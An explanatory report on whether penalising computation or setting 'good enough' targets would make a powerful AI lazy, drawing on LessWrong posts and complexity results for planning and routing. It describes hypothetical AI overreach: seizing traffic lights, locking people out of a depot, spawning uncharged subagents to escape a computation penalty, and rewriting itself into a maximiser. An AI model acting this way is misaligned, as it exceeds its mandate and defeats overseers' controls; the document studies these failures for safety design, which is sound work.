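# Penalising computation to make an AI lazy, and whether aiming for "good enough" reduces computation

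## What is the proposal to make an AI lazy by charging it for computation?

A computation penalty is a term in an AI system's goal, or in the reward its developers train it on, that lowers the system's score for each unit of computation it uses. Some people who think about AI safety have hoped that such a penalty would make a powerful system lazy, meaning that it would stop once it had a good enough answer. Money, computing power and protection against shutdown help with almost any goal, so a very capable system that pursues even a harmless goal as hard as it can has a reason to acquire them at other people's expense. The hope is that a lazy system would not make the effort to acquire them.

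The idea came up in an exchange on LessWrong, an online forum, where Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted a note on 14 April 2015 on why it is hard to design an AI that does its job without overdoing it. In a comment, a reader asked whether minimising the number of CPU cycles would "work as a lazy incentive". (A cycle is one tick of a processor's clock, so the number of cycles roughly measures how much computing a program has done.) The reader said this assumed that optimising takes "a lot more computing effort than 'rough enough' solutions", and added that such an AI would also be greener.

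One reply objected that nobody can know in advance how many cycles a problem needs. The other, dated 17 April, objected that the AI could spend a few cycles creating a subagent, a separate system that works on the AI's goal and need not share its restrictions. It linked to *Detecting agents and subagents*, a post about how one might spot a hidden agent. *The subagent problem is really hard*, a post from September of that year, describes subagents as the core failure of many ideas for AI control.

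### Maximisers, satisficers and Armstrong's distinction

Some vocabulary from economics helps here. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. Since an action can turn out in several ways, the agent multiplies the utility U of each outcome o by the probability of that outcome given the action a, and adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility:

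EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

A maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility. A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set level, called the satisficing target. Giving a maximiser a modest goal does not limit what it will do to achieve that goal. If its utility is 1 for delivering a single parcel and 0 for failing, it will still prefer a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 to one that succeeds with probability 0.999, however much the first plan harms everyone else.

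Armstrong had been writing about satisficers since at least October 2011, when he posted "Satisficers want to become maximisers". LessWrong's tag page *Satisficer* lists that post and three more of his from March 2015 alone. In April he argued that a satisficer is merely *un-optimised*. It has little incentive to push beyond its target, and a lazy way of reaching it is good enough. But it is not penalised for pushing further either, and doing so is sometimes a convenient way to reach the target. A safe design would have to be *anti-optimised*, so that optimising the universe scores worse than achieving the goal lazily.

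An agent that has to finish a van's delivery round by six o'clock could just drive the round, or it could first take control of every traffic light in the city. Both plans reach the target, so an un-optimised agent may take either, but an anti-optimised agent ranks the traffic-light plan lower.

Armstrong thought this second kind of agent very hard to build. Nobody has defined the terms, and many minor actions can set off optimisation on a huge scale, so the designer needs a precise pressure that works against every way of optimising, including ways the designer has not thought of. Penalising computing cycles looks attractive because they are easy to count and any search for a better plan uses some. But it may not discourage what Armstrong wanted to discourage, since a crude way of seizing the traffic lights might take less computation than a well-planned route.

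### Where satisficing comes from

The word "satisfice", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", comes from Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)*, traced the concept to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*, where he used it to amend the economists' view of administrative choice as maximising. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon criticised that view partly on computational grounds. Traditional theory assumes that "economic man" can calculate which available course of action will take him to the highest attainable point on his scale of preferences, and Simon wrote that recent work had raised great doubts about this model. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* gives his reasons, which were that information about the alternatives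 is costly to get and that nobody can know the consequences of many decisions.

In Simon's account, people satisfice because thinking unavoidably takes time and effort. The LessWrong reader wanted to create the same effect deliberately, by penalising computation in a machine that would otherwise have plenty to spare. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill has since made a related complaint about large language models. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that these models lack the virtue of laziness because work costs them nothing, and that they pile up code that people, being short of time, would have had to simplify. This is an engineer's opinion rather than a measurement, but it describes the gap that the penalty would fill. Running a model costs its owner money, yet that cost isn't part of the model's own score unless somebody includes it.

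### A cap, a price, or the fewest cycles

"Minimise CPU cycles" can mean at least three rules, and discussions of lazy AI often shift between them. Here, q is the quality of a plan, in points, and c is the number of units of computation the agent uses.

- **Computation cap.** The designer sets a fixed limit B. The agent picks the plan with the highest q among those with c ≤ B.
- **Price per unit.** The designer sets a price λ. The agent picks the plan with the highest q − λc.
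- **Fewest cycles.** The designer sets a satisficing target T. The agent picks the plan with the lowest c among those with q ≥ T.

The reader's wording in 2015 is closest to the fewest-cycles rule, while the computation penalty, strictly speaking, is the price.

In the delivery example, using invented numbers, the van would drive 160 km if it visited the addresses in the sequence in which customers placed their orders. Each kilometre saved is worth one point. A planning program can find a rough round by always sending the van to the nearest unvisited address, which uses 2 units of computation and gives a round of 110 km, worth 50 points. It can also compare a great many possible routes, which uses 500 units and gives a careful round of 100 km, worth 60 points.

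| Rule | Rough round | Careful round | The agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1,000 units | 50 points | 60 points | careful |
| Cap of 100 units | 50 points | over the cap | rough |
| Price of 0.01 points per unit | 49.98 points | 55 points | careful |
| Price of 0.05 points per unit | 49.9 points | 35 points | rough |
| Fewest cycles, target of 45 points | 2 units | 500 units | rough |
| Fewest cycles, target of 55 points | misses the target | 500 units | careful |

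Each rule can succeed or fail at making the agent lazy, depending on a number that somebody has to choose. The rules also fail in different ways. Under a generous cap on computation, for example, the agent is still an ordinary maximiser and has no reason to use less than the cap allows.

When computation has a price, the careful round is worth planning only if the gain in quality exceeds the price of the extra computation. Here the switch to the rough round comes at (60 − 50) / (500 − 2), or about 0.02 points per unit. That threshold depends on the stakes. If each kilometre is worth ten points instead of one, the careful round scores higher even at a price of 0.05, by 575 points to 499.9. A price that makes an agent lazy about parcels may therefore do nothing to restrain it when it has more to gain, which is when a safety measure matters most. A very high price can prevent useful planning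 altogether. With each kilometre worth one point, even the rough round is not worth planning above 25 points per unit, and the van makes its deliveries in the order the orders arrived.

The fewest-cycles rule is the only one of the three that gives no credit for quality above the target, but the agent still has to minimise cycles. A third round that just passed 45 points using a single unit would beat both of the others, so the agent would have reason to look for it, except that looking also uses cycles. Only someone who has already run both methods could fill in the table, whereas the agent has to choose how long to search before it knows how many cycles the search will use or what it will find.

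### Deliberation and execution

So far the example counts only deliberation, the computation that an agent spends on choosing a plan. Carrying out the plan takes computation too. Suppose the van drives itself and uses 60 units per kilometre. The rough round then takes 6,602 units, 2 for planning and 6,600 for driving. The careful round takes 6,500, with 500 for planning and 6,000 for driving. The careful round now uses less computation overall, because the extra planning saves more computation on the road than it uses. In this example, the reader's assumption about "rough enough" solutions holds for deliberation but not for total computation.

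A designer who wants a lazy agent therefore has to decide which computation to penalise. Penalising the total can lead the agent to plan more, as it does here. If the designer penalises only deliberation, the agent has a reason to set off with almost no plan and work out each turn on the road, because computation done there counts as execution.

Simon drew a related distinction in his later work. He called behaviour substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals within the limits of the situation, however the agent arrived at it. Procedural rationality concerns the process of reaching that behaviour. The target of 45 points is a standard for the round itself, whereas a penalty on deliberation applies to the process that produced the round. There is no general reason why lowering the standard must shorten the process, and whether it usually does depends on the problem and the method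 used to solve it.

### Later proposals

In *Laziness in AI*, Henage (2022) suggested harsh utility penalties for hard work, above all for hard work right now. He observed that most humans do not spend sixty years gathering resources and bending others to their will, and attributed this to motivation rather than a lack of intelligence. In his example, half of the AI's utility function at any given time depends on not working above some threshold during the next hour. An AI that stays below that threshold has permanently secured 50% of its utility after one hour, 75% after two and 87.5% after three.

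Henage added the element of time. His rule is a kind of hourly cap, which the AI can break if it accepts the loss. After n hours within the cap, the secured share is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which passes 99.9% at the tenth hour. The AI still has a reason to be lazy after that, because nothing it does can change the part already secured, and half of whatever remains always depends on the coming hour. The shares 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to the whole utility function, so a designer who wanted any deliveries would have to reserve a portion for them. Henage also left open what counts as work.

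One of his commenters, Jon Garcia, suggested two answers to that. The AI could estimate the physical energy needed to reach each goal and reject goals that need too much. An AI that values smiling faces would then speak friendly words to everybody rather than wire up everyone's facial muscles. Or the AI could minimise the computation needed for planning, and so prefer simple plans, which people would find easier to understand and react to. The first approach penalises carrying out a plan and the second penalises working it out, and the self-driving van shows that these penalties can favour different plans. Garcia didn't claim that either approach was guaranteed to work. Another commenter, Garrett Baker, objected that nobody could get an AI limited in this way to do anything particularly complex or clever.

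A different proposal on LessWrong, also called lazy AI, rewards the system for stopping instead of penalising effort. The reward is 1 whenever the task is complete and the system is passive, and 0 otherwise. A separate module checks whether the result is sufficient, and the system needs a human's permission to do anything further. The proposal addresses what an agent does after reaching its target, which caps and penalties leave open. It does not make the agent think less beforehand, since a system that deliberated for a month and then became passive would still receive the full reward from then on. If the rewards add up over time, the system also gains from every additional moment in which the task stays complete and nobody disturbs it, which could give it a reason to guard the result while it is still allowed to act.

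Both proposals write laziness into the agent's goal. Developers of present systems have less direct means, because they train a model on rewards and then find out what it has learned. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a page in the online resources for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers training that would penalise an AI for working hard on problems that did not require it. It predicts that this would produce a superficial fix that would not survive in a system smart enough to cure cancer, because pushing on reality is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing a little and no more. The prediction is based on general experience with the problem, not on a derivation or an experiment. The page also guesses that companies would not try such training, since tenacious systems are more profitable.

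Researchers do, however, train models with one narrow penalty of this kind. A language model produces text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one, and many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A length penalty lowers the training reward for each token of output. This lets researchers test part of the 2015 suggestion, though a model trained to write less has not necessarily acquired the goal of computing less.

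The suggestion works as a safety measure only if five conditions hold. Finding an adequate answer must take less computation than finding the best one, at least on the problems that matter. An agent with a satisficing target, or with a penalty on its computation, must stop when it has found an adequate answer. Somebody must be able to set the cap, the penalty or the target without knowing beforehand how much computation the problem needs. The agent must be unable to do uncounted computation elsewhere, for example through a subagent. Finally, an agent that computes little must also change little in the world.

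## Is an adequate answer cheaper to compute than the best one?

An adequate answer never needs more computation than the best one, because any method that finds the best answer has also found an adequate one. The LessWrong reader's assumption is therefore right about the direction of the difference, but the size of the saving varies enormously from problem to problem.

Computer scientists compare problems by how fast the computation they require grows as the problem gets bigger. They count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. With 60 items, n³ is 216,000 steps. A method that goes through every subset of the items needs 2ⁿ steps, which for 60 items is more than a billion billion.

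The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" can be checked quickly, given the right evidence. "Is there a delivery round of at most 100 km?" is one, because anyone can add up the distances on a proposed round. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every question in NP. Researchers have proved that thousands of problems are NP-hard and have not found a fast method for any of them, so most believe that none exists. Nobody has proved this, and the hardness results below assume it.

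### Blocksworld, where settling for less saves a lot

Blocksworld is an old test problem in AI planning. The task is to turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another, on a table with room for all of them. Each move takes one block with nothing on top of it and puts it on the table or on another uncovered block. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) proved that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard.

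Finding a plan is easy if it need not be the shortest. One method is to move every misplaced block to the table, then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. A block is misplaced if it, or anything underneath it, is not where the goal requires. Any plan must move each misplaced block at least once, and this one moves each at most twice, so it is at most twice as long as the shortest plan.

Suppose six blocks stand in three stacks, with A on B, C on D and E on F. The goal is two stacks of three, one with C on E and E on B, and the other with A on D and D on F. Only B and F are already in place, so every plan needs at least four moves.

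- **Unstack and rebuild, seven moves.** A, C and E go to the table, where D already is. Then E goes onto B, C onto E, D onto F and A onto D.
- **Shortest plan, five moves.** A goes to the table. Then E goes onto B, C onto E, D onto F and A onto D.

Four moves are not enough, because A can't move to its final position until C and E have moved, and C and E can't move to theirs until A has been moved to uncover B. Gupta and Nau call this a deadlock. Here A is in two deadlocks, one with C and one with E, and putting A on the table breaks both. Putting C or E there first breaks only one, and the plan then takes at least six moves.

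It is easy to see which block to move when there are only six, but with thousands of blocks and overlapping deadlocks, finding a shortest plan requires finding the smallest set of extra moves that breaks every deadlock. Gupta and Nau showed that this choice is the only thing that makes the problem hard. Without deadlocks, a simple method that puts a block in its final place whenever it can finds a shortest plan in polynomial time.

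The difference is large in practice too. Slaney and Thiebaux (1996), in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, wrote programs that handled ten thousand blocks in a second, with plans that were on average well under twice the shortest length. They conjectured that, as the number of blocks grows, the simplest method might do as well on average as an optimal one. Their program for finding shortest plans, offered on their software page *Blocks World*, handles up to about 150 blocks. The saving is in computing the plan, not in carrying it out, and the seven-move plan above still takes two extra moves.

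### Finding the best delivery round and proving that it is the best

The delivery van faces the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every address and returns to the start. This is also NP-hard, but again a simple method guarantees a route at most twice as long as the shortest. A computer can quickly find the shortest network of roads that joins all the addresses, and the van can visit them all by driving each link once in each direction. The network is no longer than the shortest route, because removing one leg from that route leaves a network that still joins all the addresses.

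Good heuristics (methods that usually work well but guarantee nothing) come far closer than that. One famous test case has 85,900 points and, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, arose from chip design at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. The first tour on the university's list of records, from June 1991, is 142,514,146 units long. The shortest possible tour is 142,382,641 units, so the 1991 tour was within 0.1% of the best. Closing that gap took 13 more years and 14 further records, the last set by the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun in May 2004. Methods and machines both improved over those years, so the dates don't measure computation, but removing the last 0.1% was clearly much harder than finding a very good tour.

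In May 2004 nobody knew that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) describes the computation that proved it was, which left the tour unchanged and used more than 136 years of processor time. The University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900* dates the work to between February 2005 and April 2006, on clusters of machines when they were otherwise free. Checking the finished proof took 568.9 hours, or nearly 24 days, on one machine.

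To prove that a tour is the shortest possible, the program first solves an easier version of the problem, in which a tour may use fractions of a road. The easier version also allows every real tour, so the length of its best solution is a lower bound, meaning that no real tour can be shorter. The program then adds rules that exclude fractional solutions and splits the possible tours into cases, until the lower bound in every case reaches the length of the best known tour.

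A more recent computation shows the same pattern with better timings. In December 2024 a team at Waterloo sent Helsgaun the distances between 81,998 bars in South Korea. The University of Waterloo's *Slice of Jeju* reports that he had a tour 0.09% longer than the shortest within an hour, and a shortest tour by the next day. Proving that it was the shortest took roughly 44 years of processor time, spread over three months. For the World TSP, a still larger test case, nobody has proved that the best known tour is the shortest. The best tour in the University of Waterloo's *Solving TSPs* dates from 2013 and has length 7,515,772,212, while the best lower bound is 7,512,218,268. That tour is therefore within 0.05% of the shortest possible and may well be the shortest.

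These records can make optimising appear to need more computation than it does. A maximiser whose only goal is to drive a short route does not need the proof. It would use Helsgaun's tour, and the computation it needed would be much closer to a satisficer's than the 136 years suggest.

The wording of a target matters for the same reason. An agent whose target is a round of at most 110 km can confirm success by adding up the distances. If the target is a round within 1% of the best, the agent also needs a lower bound on the length of the best round. In Blocksworld, counting the misplaced blocks gives a rough lower bound with almost no computation, but finding a tight one can take more computation than any other part of the work.

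### Targets close to the best possible

At the optimum itself, the saving disappears. Suppose that somebody had a cheap program that could say, for any distance, whether a round that short exists. The van's owner knows only that the best round is somewhere between 1 and 160 km, in whole kilometres. If it is in fact 100 km, seven questions are enough to find this out:

| Is there a round of at most... | Answer | The best round is between... |
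|---|---|---|
| 80 km? | no | 81 and 160 km |
| 120 km? | yes | 81 and 120 km |
| 100 km? | yes | 81 and 100 km |
| 90 km? | no | 91 and 100 km |
| 95 km? | no | 96 and 100 km |
| 98 km? | no | 99 and 100 km |
| 99 km? | no | 100 km |

Each question halves the range, so the number of questions grows very slowly with the size of the range. For the 85,900-point problem, starting from the 1991 record, 28 questions would be enough. The owner could then find the round itself by closing one road at a time and asking whether a 100 km round still exists. If it does, the road stays closed; otherwise it reopens. The roads still open at the end form a shortest round.

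If satisficing took little computation at every target, optimising would too. Since optimising is NP-hard, no fast method can determine, for every target, whether some answer meets it. Gupta and Nau relied on this link when they replaced "find the shortest plan" with "is there a plan of length L or less?" and proved the second question hard.

The last "yes" and the last "no" in the table also correspond to finding and proving. Finding a 100 km round is enough to establish the "yes", but the "no" at 99 km requires a proof that covers every possible round. A designer who didn't know the optimum might accidentally set the target at 99 km, which no round can meet. Unless the agent proved this or had a separate rule for giving up, it would keep searching after a maximiser had settled on 100 km.

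### Problems where a modest target is already hard

With delivery rounds, the difficulty seems to be confined to the last fraction of a percent of improvement. But Arora's (1998) survey of the field lists several well-known problems for which reaching certain reasonable-looking approximations is no easier than finding the optimum.

MAX-3SAT is the clearest example. The problem is to assign true or false to a set of variables so that as many clauses as possible are satisfied, where a clause is a condition such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Here, each clause involves exactly three variables. Only one of the eight ways to set them breaks the clause, so random values satisfy each clause with probability 7/8. With 800 clauses, random values satisfy 700 on average. A computer can guarantee at least 700 by fixing the variables one at a time, always choosing a value that keeps the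 expected number of satisfied clauses from falling.

Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001) that it is NP-hard to guarantee satisfying any fixed fraction of the clauses above 7/8, even when some choice of values satisfies all of them. Guaranteeing 87.5% takes very little computation, while guaranteeing 88.5% is NP-hard, as is guaranteeing 100%. A designer who didn't know Håstad's theorem would have no reason to expect 88.5% to be so much harder than 87.5%.

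Håstad's result for equations shows that doing slightly better than random on a system with a few errors can be harder than solving an error-free system perfectly. Each equation specifies whether the sum of three unknown zeros and ones is odd or even. If some choice of values satisfies every equation, the standard school method of eliminating unknowns one by one finds it quickly. Suppose instead that a small share of the equations are wrong, so that the best choice satisfies, say, 99% of them. Random guessing satisfies half on average, but guaranteeing 51% is NP-hard. Elimination no longer works because a single wrong equation can spoil everything derived from it.

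The travelling salesman problem is as bad as this when the distances can be any numbers at all. *Hardness of Approximation* (Ngo, 2006) points out that it is then NP-hard even to tell whether a tour of length 0 exists. Imagine that some roads are free, the rest have tolls, and the van has to make its round as cheaply as possible. A method that always came within a factor of two, or even a million, of the cheapest round would have to find a free round whenever there was one, because a million times zero is still zero. The out-and-back trick above works because a detour is never shorter than the direct road, whereas a detour can have lower tolls.

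General planning, which is closest to what people have in mind when they worry about a powerful AI, looks even worse in theory. A general planner starts with a list of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions that each change some facts provided that others hold, and a goal. It may have to find any plan that reaches the goal, the shortest plan, or, when actions are weighted differently, the plan with the lowest total weight. *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* reports that all three problems are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other problem in the class. The result for finding any plan goes back to Bylander (1994). By this measure, an agent saves no computation by accepting any plan that reaches the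 goal.

One reason is that plans can be extremely long. Thirty true-or-false facts allow more than a billion states of the world, and the only route to the goal may pass through a large share of them. Gupta and Nau studied a harder Blocksworld, where the table has limited room and the blocks differ in size. They found that the shortest plan for some tasks grows exponentially in length, and an adequate plan must be at least that long. The Tower of Hanoi is a familiar puzzle of this type. A player moves discs between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

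Two PSPACE-complete problems can still differ greatly in running time. In practice, planning programs that accept any plan handle much bigger problems than programs that must find the best one. The structure of a particular problem can also make finding the best solution harder than finding any solution, even where the general theory shows no difference. Bylander mentions a proof that finding the shortest solution to the sliding-tile puzzle, on boards of any size, is NP-hard, but solving the puzzle row by row finds some solution in polynomial time.

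### How many options are good enough

Much also depends on how common adequate options are. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) studies this in bandit problems, where an agent can learn the values of its options only by trying them. In the paper's simplest example, there are K options, each with a fixed value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that tries them in order and stops at the first one worth at least 1 − ε needs about 1/ε tries on average, however many options there are. The chance that it has found the best option after t tries is at most t/K.

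Russo and Van Roy also give formulas for how much information the agent needs to identify its choice. With a million options they work out as follows (the bits for the three lower targets are the values for a very large number of options):

| Target | Average number of tries | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.05 of the top value | 20 | 5.7 bits |
| Within 0.01 | 100 | 8.1 bits |
| Within 0.001 | 1,000 | 11.4 bits |
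| The best of the million | all 1,000,000, to be certain | 19.9 bits |

An agent that always seeks the best option can lose far more reward than one that settles for a good one. Thompson sampling, a popular learning method, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given what the agent has observed so far. With unlimited options, it never tries the same one twice, because there is always a better one. Russo and Van Roy compared it with a version that settles for a good option, measuring how much reward each loses relative to always having the best option. When each step counts 0.01% less than the one before, Thompson sampling loses 5,000 points and the other version loses at most 100.

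They prove more generally that coming within a set distance of the best never takes more information than identifying the best. This supports the reader's assumption, but the result concerns information rather than computation. An agent with all the information it needs can still face an NP-hard calculation, as the van does with a complete road map. Each try in a bandit problem is also an action in the world rather than a step of thought, so much of the saving is in what this report calls execution.

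The example also depends on adequate options being common. If a share p of the options is adequate and nothing indicates where they are, random search takes about 1/p tries. That is 20 tries if one option in twenty is adequate and a billion if one in a billion is, so a satisficer may still have to search a great deal.

### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness describes the worst case. It implies that no fast method solves every instance of a problem, however large, but a particular instance may still be easy, and hard ones may be rare. Many NP-hard problems of moderate size are easy in practice. The Waterloo team's program, on its default settings, can find the shortest tour of 2,141 stops in the Korean city of Daejeon and prove that it is the shortest. According to *A Speed-Up for Helsgaun's TSP Heuristic by Relaxing the Positive Gain Criterion* (2024), the quick heuristic that this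 program runs first almost always finds the optimal tour on small problems with ordinary distances, and the rest of the computation only has to prove it. On such problems, an agent that aims for the best tour does little extra computation if it doesn't need the proof.

The same caution applies to the discouraging results. Håstad proved that no fast method can guarantee 88.5% on every formula (unless every problem in NP has a fast method), but a simple method might reach 95% on most of the formulas people want to solve. Nobody has shown whether a powerful AI would mostly face hard instances or easy ones. Researchers have decades of test cases for planning delivery rounds, but no such collection for running a company or designing a drug.

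The computation a target requires therefore depends on where it lies between the quality a crude method reaches and the best possible. The van's nearest-address method already reaches 50 points, so lowering the target from 50 to 20 saves nothing. Above 50, the computation required rises up to the optimum, which is 60 points if the 100 km round is the shortest. It may rise gently for most of the way, as with Helsgaun's tours, or all at once, as with MAX-3SAT. If the optimum is 60, no amount of computation can reach 61. Aiming for "good enough" takes little computation only if the designer sets the target in the right part of this range, and the designer usually has to do so without knowing what a crude method would score or what the optimum is.

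## When does an agent stop thinking if its goal is satisficing, or if thought has a price?

Finding an adequate answer may take far less computation than finding the best one, but an agent uses less only if it stops once it has an adequate answer. Whether it stops depends on how its designer turned "good enough" into a goal. People who write about lazy AI use "satisficer" for at least three different agents, and only one of them reliably stops when computation isn't penalised.

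### Three satisficers with free computation

The philosopher David Schmidtz treated satisficing as a rule for ending a search. In his example (*Rationality within Reason*, 1992), a satisficer walks along a cafeteria counter and takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. An optimiser keeps looking until the counter or the time runs out, then takes the best meal. An agent that follows the satisficer's rule does what the LessWrong reader hoped for. With a target of 45 points, the delivery agent finds the rough round, worth 50 points, after 2 units of computation and sets off, even if further planning carries no penalty.

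This stopping-rule satisficer stops because its designer wrote the stop into its procedure, and it gains nothing by stopping. Its choice also depends on the order in which options occur to it, so it would choose the plan to seize the traffic lights if that came up before the rough round. The rule doesn't make the target modest either. Schmidtz notes that a satisficer can have wildly immoderate ideas about what counts as satisfactory, such as being a millionaire by thirty.

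A designer might instead build a maximiser whose utility has a ceiling. The agent with a single parcel to deliver was an example, and it still preferred the plan more likely to succeed. Suppose another agent's utility is 1 if the van leaves with exactly 50 parcels and 0 otherwise. The agent can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly.

Suppose the first count has a 10% chance of being wrong, and each recount cuts the remaining chance of error tenfold because the agent corrects any mistakes it finds.

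| Recount | Chance of error afterwards | Gain in expected utility | Gain minus a price of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.09 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.0009 | −0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.001% | 0.00009 | −0.00091 |

All the recounts together can add at most 0.1, but each of them adds something, so without a penalty on computation this ceiling satisficer never has a reason to stop checking. If the van had to finish its round by six o'clock, the agent would keep counting until the last moment that still let the van finish on time. It stops earlier only if recounts are penalised, and with a penalty of 0.001 per recount it makes two. Recounting parcels is harmless, but the agent has the same kind of reason to lock everybody else out of the depot.

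The remaining type of satisficer only needs its expected utility to pass a set level. If that level is 0.95, the van's agent may stop after one recount, which brings it to 0.99, but it may also carry on, because nothing in its goal favours stopping. Armstrong made this complaint on 5 March 2015, in a post that LessWrong's *Satisficer* page lists as "Satisficers' undefined behaviour". His agent needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. But it could also write a giant Harry Potter story first, or rewrite itself as a maximiser of almost any goal, as long as the button still gets pressed.

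The goal leaves open what the agent does, so its behaviour depends on details of the program that generates its plans. Armstrong concluded that a designer who wants the agent to do the minimum required has to build that in deliberately. The designer also has to build in a preference for less computation, because an agent that only needs to reach 0.95 meets its goal equally well whether it recounts once or a million times.

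### A price for each step of search

Penalising computation gives the agent its own reason to stop thinking. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) works out a simple case. An embedded agent does its thinking inside the world that its goal is about, so its goal can depend on how much it computes. LessWrong files the post under *Mild Optimization*, its label for attempts to make an agent optimise less hard.

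An agent searching for a plan is like a player buying tickets from a slot machine. Each ticket costs c and carries a random number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The player can buy as many tickets as they like, but can cash in only the highest. A ticket stands for a plan, its number for the plan's value, and c for the computation the agent uses to think of the plan and evaluate it.

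Let x be the best number so far. The next ticket beats it with probability 1 − x. When it does, it lands on average halfway between x and 1, an improvement of (1 − x)/2. The expected gain from one more ticket is therefore

(1 − x) · (1 − x)/2 = (1 − x)²/2

Another ticket is worth buying while this exceeds c. The two are equal when (1 − x)² = 2c, which gives the stopping threshold, the quality at which the agent does best to stop:

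x* = 1 − √(2c)

A ticket reaches the threshold with probability 1 − x*, or √(2c), so, as in any random search for an adequate option,

expected number of draws = 1/√(2c)

The player only needs to look one ticket ahead. Their best number never falls, and the higher it is, the less they can expect to gain from another ticket. So if the next ticket isn't worth its price, no later ticket will be either.

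| Price per draw | Stopping threshold | Expected draws | Average value of the accepted option | Average total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

In every row, the average accepted value minus the total paid equals the threshold, so the threshold is also the net gain the agent expects from the whole search before starting it. The amount of search responds only weakly to the price. From the bottom row to the top, the price rises 400-fold and the number of draws falls 20-fold. Above a price of 0.5, the agent does not draw at all, because an average ticket is worth only 0.5.

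The player in this model is an ordinary maximiser, but it looks like a satisficer because it takes the first option above 0.8. Schmidtz had described this kind of agent in a footnote as a more subtle kind of optimiser. The agent multiplies the probability of finding a better option by the utility of finding one, subtracts the utility lost by searching further, and stops when the result is below zero. This is the same as the ticket calculation if "utility" of finding a better option means the improvement over the option in hand.

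Schmidtz argued that the subtle optimiser is not a satisficer, even when both stop at the same point, because they stop for different reasons and need different information. A satisficer has to know its target and how good its current option is. The subtle optimiser also has to know what it loses by searching longer and how good the options it has not seen are likely to be. If either changes, the optimiser's threshold changes too, while the satisficer's target stays where the designer set it.

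Kinniment suggested, tentatively and for this model only, that the ticket buyer's restraint might survive by default if it could rewrite its own program. An agent with that ability has a reason to keep a rule only if the rule serves its goal. A satisficer often has no such reason to keep its rule, since becoming a maximiser may satisfy it just as well. The ticket buyer is already a maximiser. At a price of 0.02 per draw, stopping at 0.8 is the best policy by its own utility function, and a version of itself that searched harder would score lower. The model assumes that the agent pays for every draw, so it does not cover an agent that can delegate the search to something that isn't charged.

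Penalising all computation could even lead an agent to switch itself off. In another of Kinniment's examples, an agent gets a reward for each puzzle it solves in a set period, and the puzzles get harder. Once the agent is confident of its answers, the penalty for more checking outweighs the reward it would gain, so it does best to use as little computation as possible from then on. But if the puzzles are too hard or the penalty is too high, it does best to give up as soon as it realises this. That may be acceptable for safety, but the owner gets no puzzles solved.

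The ticket machine is a special case of the Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the late 1970s, before the post was written. A player faces boxes with unknown prizes, pays to open each one and keeps the best prize found. When the boxes are all alike, the player should open them until a prize reaches the level at which the expected improvement from opening another box equals the cost of opening it.

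Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, applied this to language models. They treated each generated answer as a box and had a second model score it. The usual method generates a fixed number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Their method estimates the stopping threshold as the answers come in, and it reached the same scores with 15–35% fewer answers on average. This saved computation, but a separate program decided when to stop, and the language model had no goal that penalised computation.

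*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) uses a variant for language-model agents in which one box holds the prize. The agent can commit to a box without opening it, or check it first. If it commits, its expected reward is the probability that the box is the right one, so the best policy only needs to consider the most likely box. As in the parcel count, an agent that is already sure enough has no reason to check again.

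### Higher stakes bring the search back

In the delivery example, a price restrained the agent less when more was at stake, and the ticket model shows how much less. Suppose every ticket pays K times as much while the price of a draw stays the same. One more draw now gains K(1 − x)²/2 on average, so the threshold becomes 1 − √(2c/K) and the expected number of draws becomes √(K/2c), which grows as the square root of the stakes. At a price of 0.02, raising K from 1 to 10,000 raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.998 and the expected number of draws from 5 to 500.

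Multiplying an agent's payoffs by K has the same effect on its choices as dividing the penalty on computation by K. To keep the agent equally lazy, a designer therefore has to raise the penalty in proportion to the payoffs, which requires knowing how large they are.

How much searching comes back depends on how the options' values are distributed. Tickets that run from 0 to 1 are a mild case, because no ticket is worth more than 1 and the agent soon finds one close to that. Kalayci and colleagues also work through exponential values, which have no upper limit but become rarer at a steady rate as they get larger. If the average value is m, the threshold is m · ln(m/c). A draw reaches it with probability c/m, so the agent makes m/c draws on average. Multiplying the payoffs by K therefore multiplies both m and the average number of draws by K.

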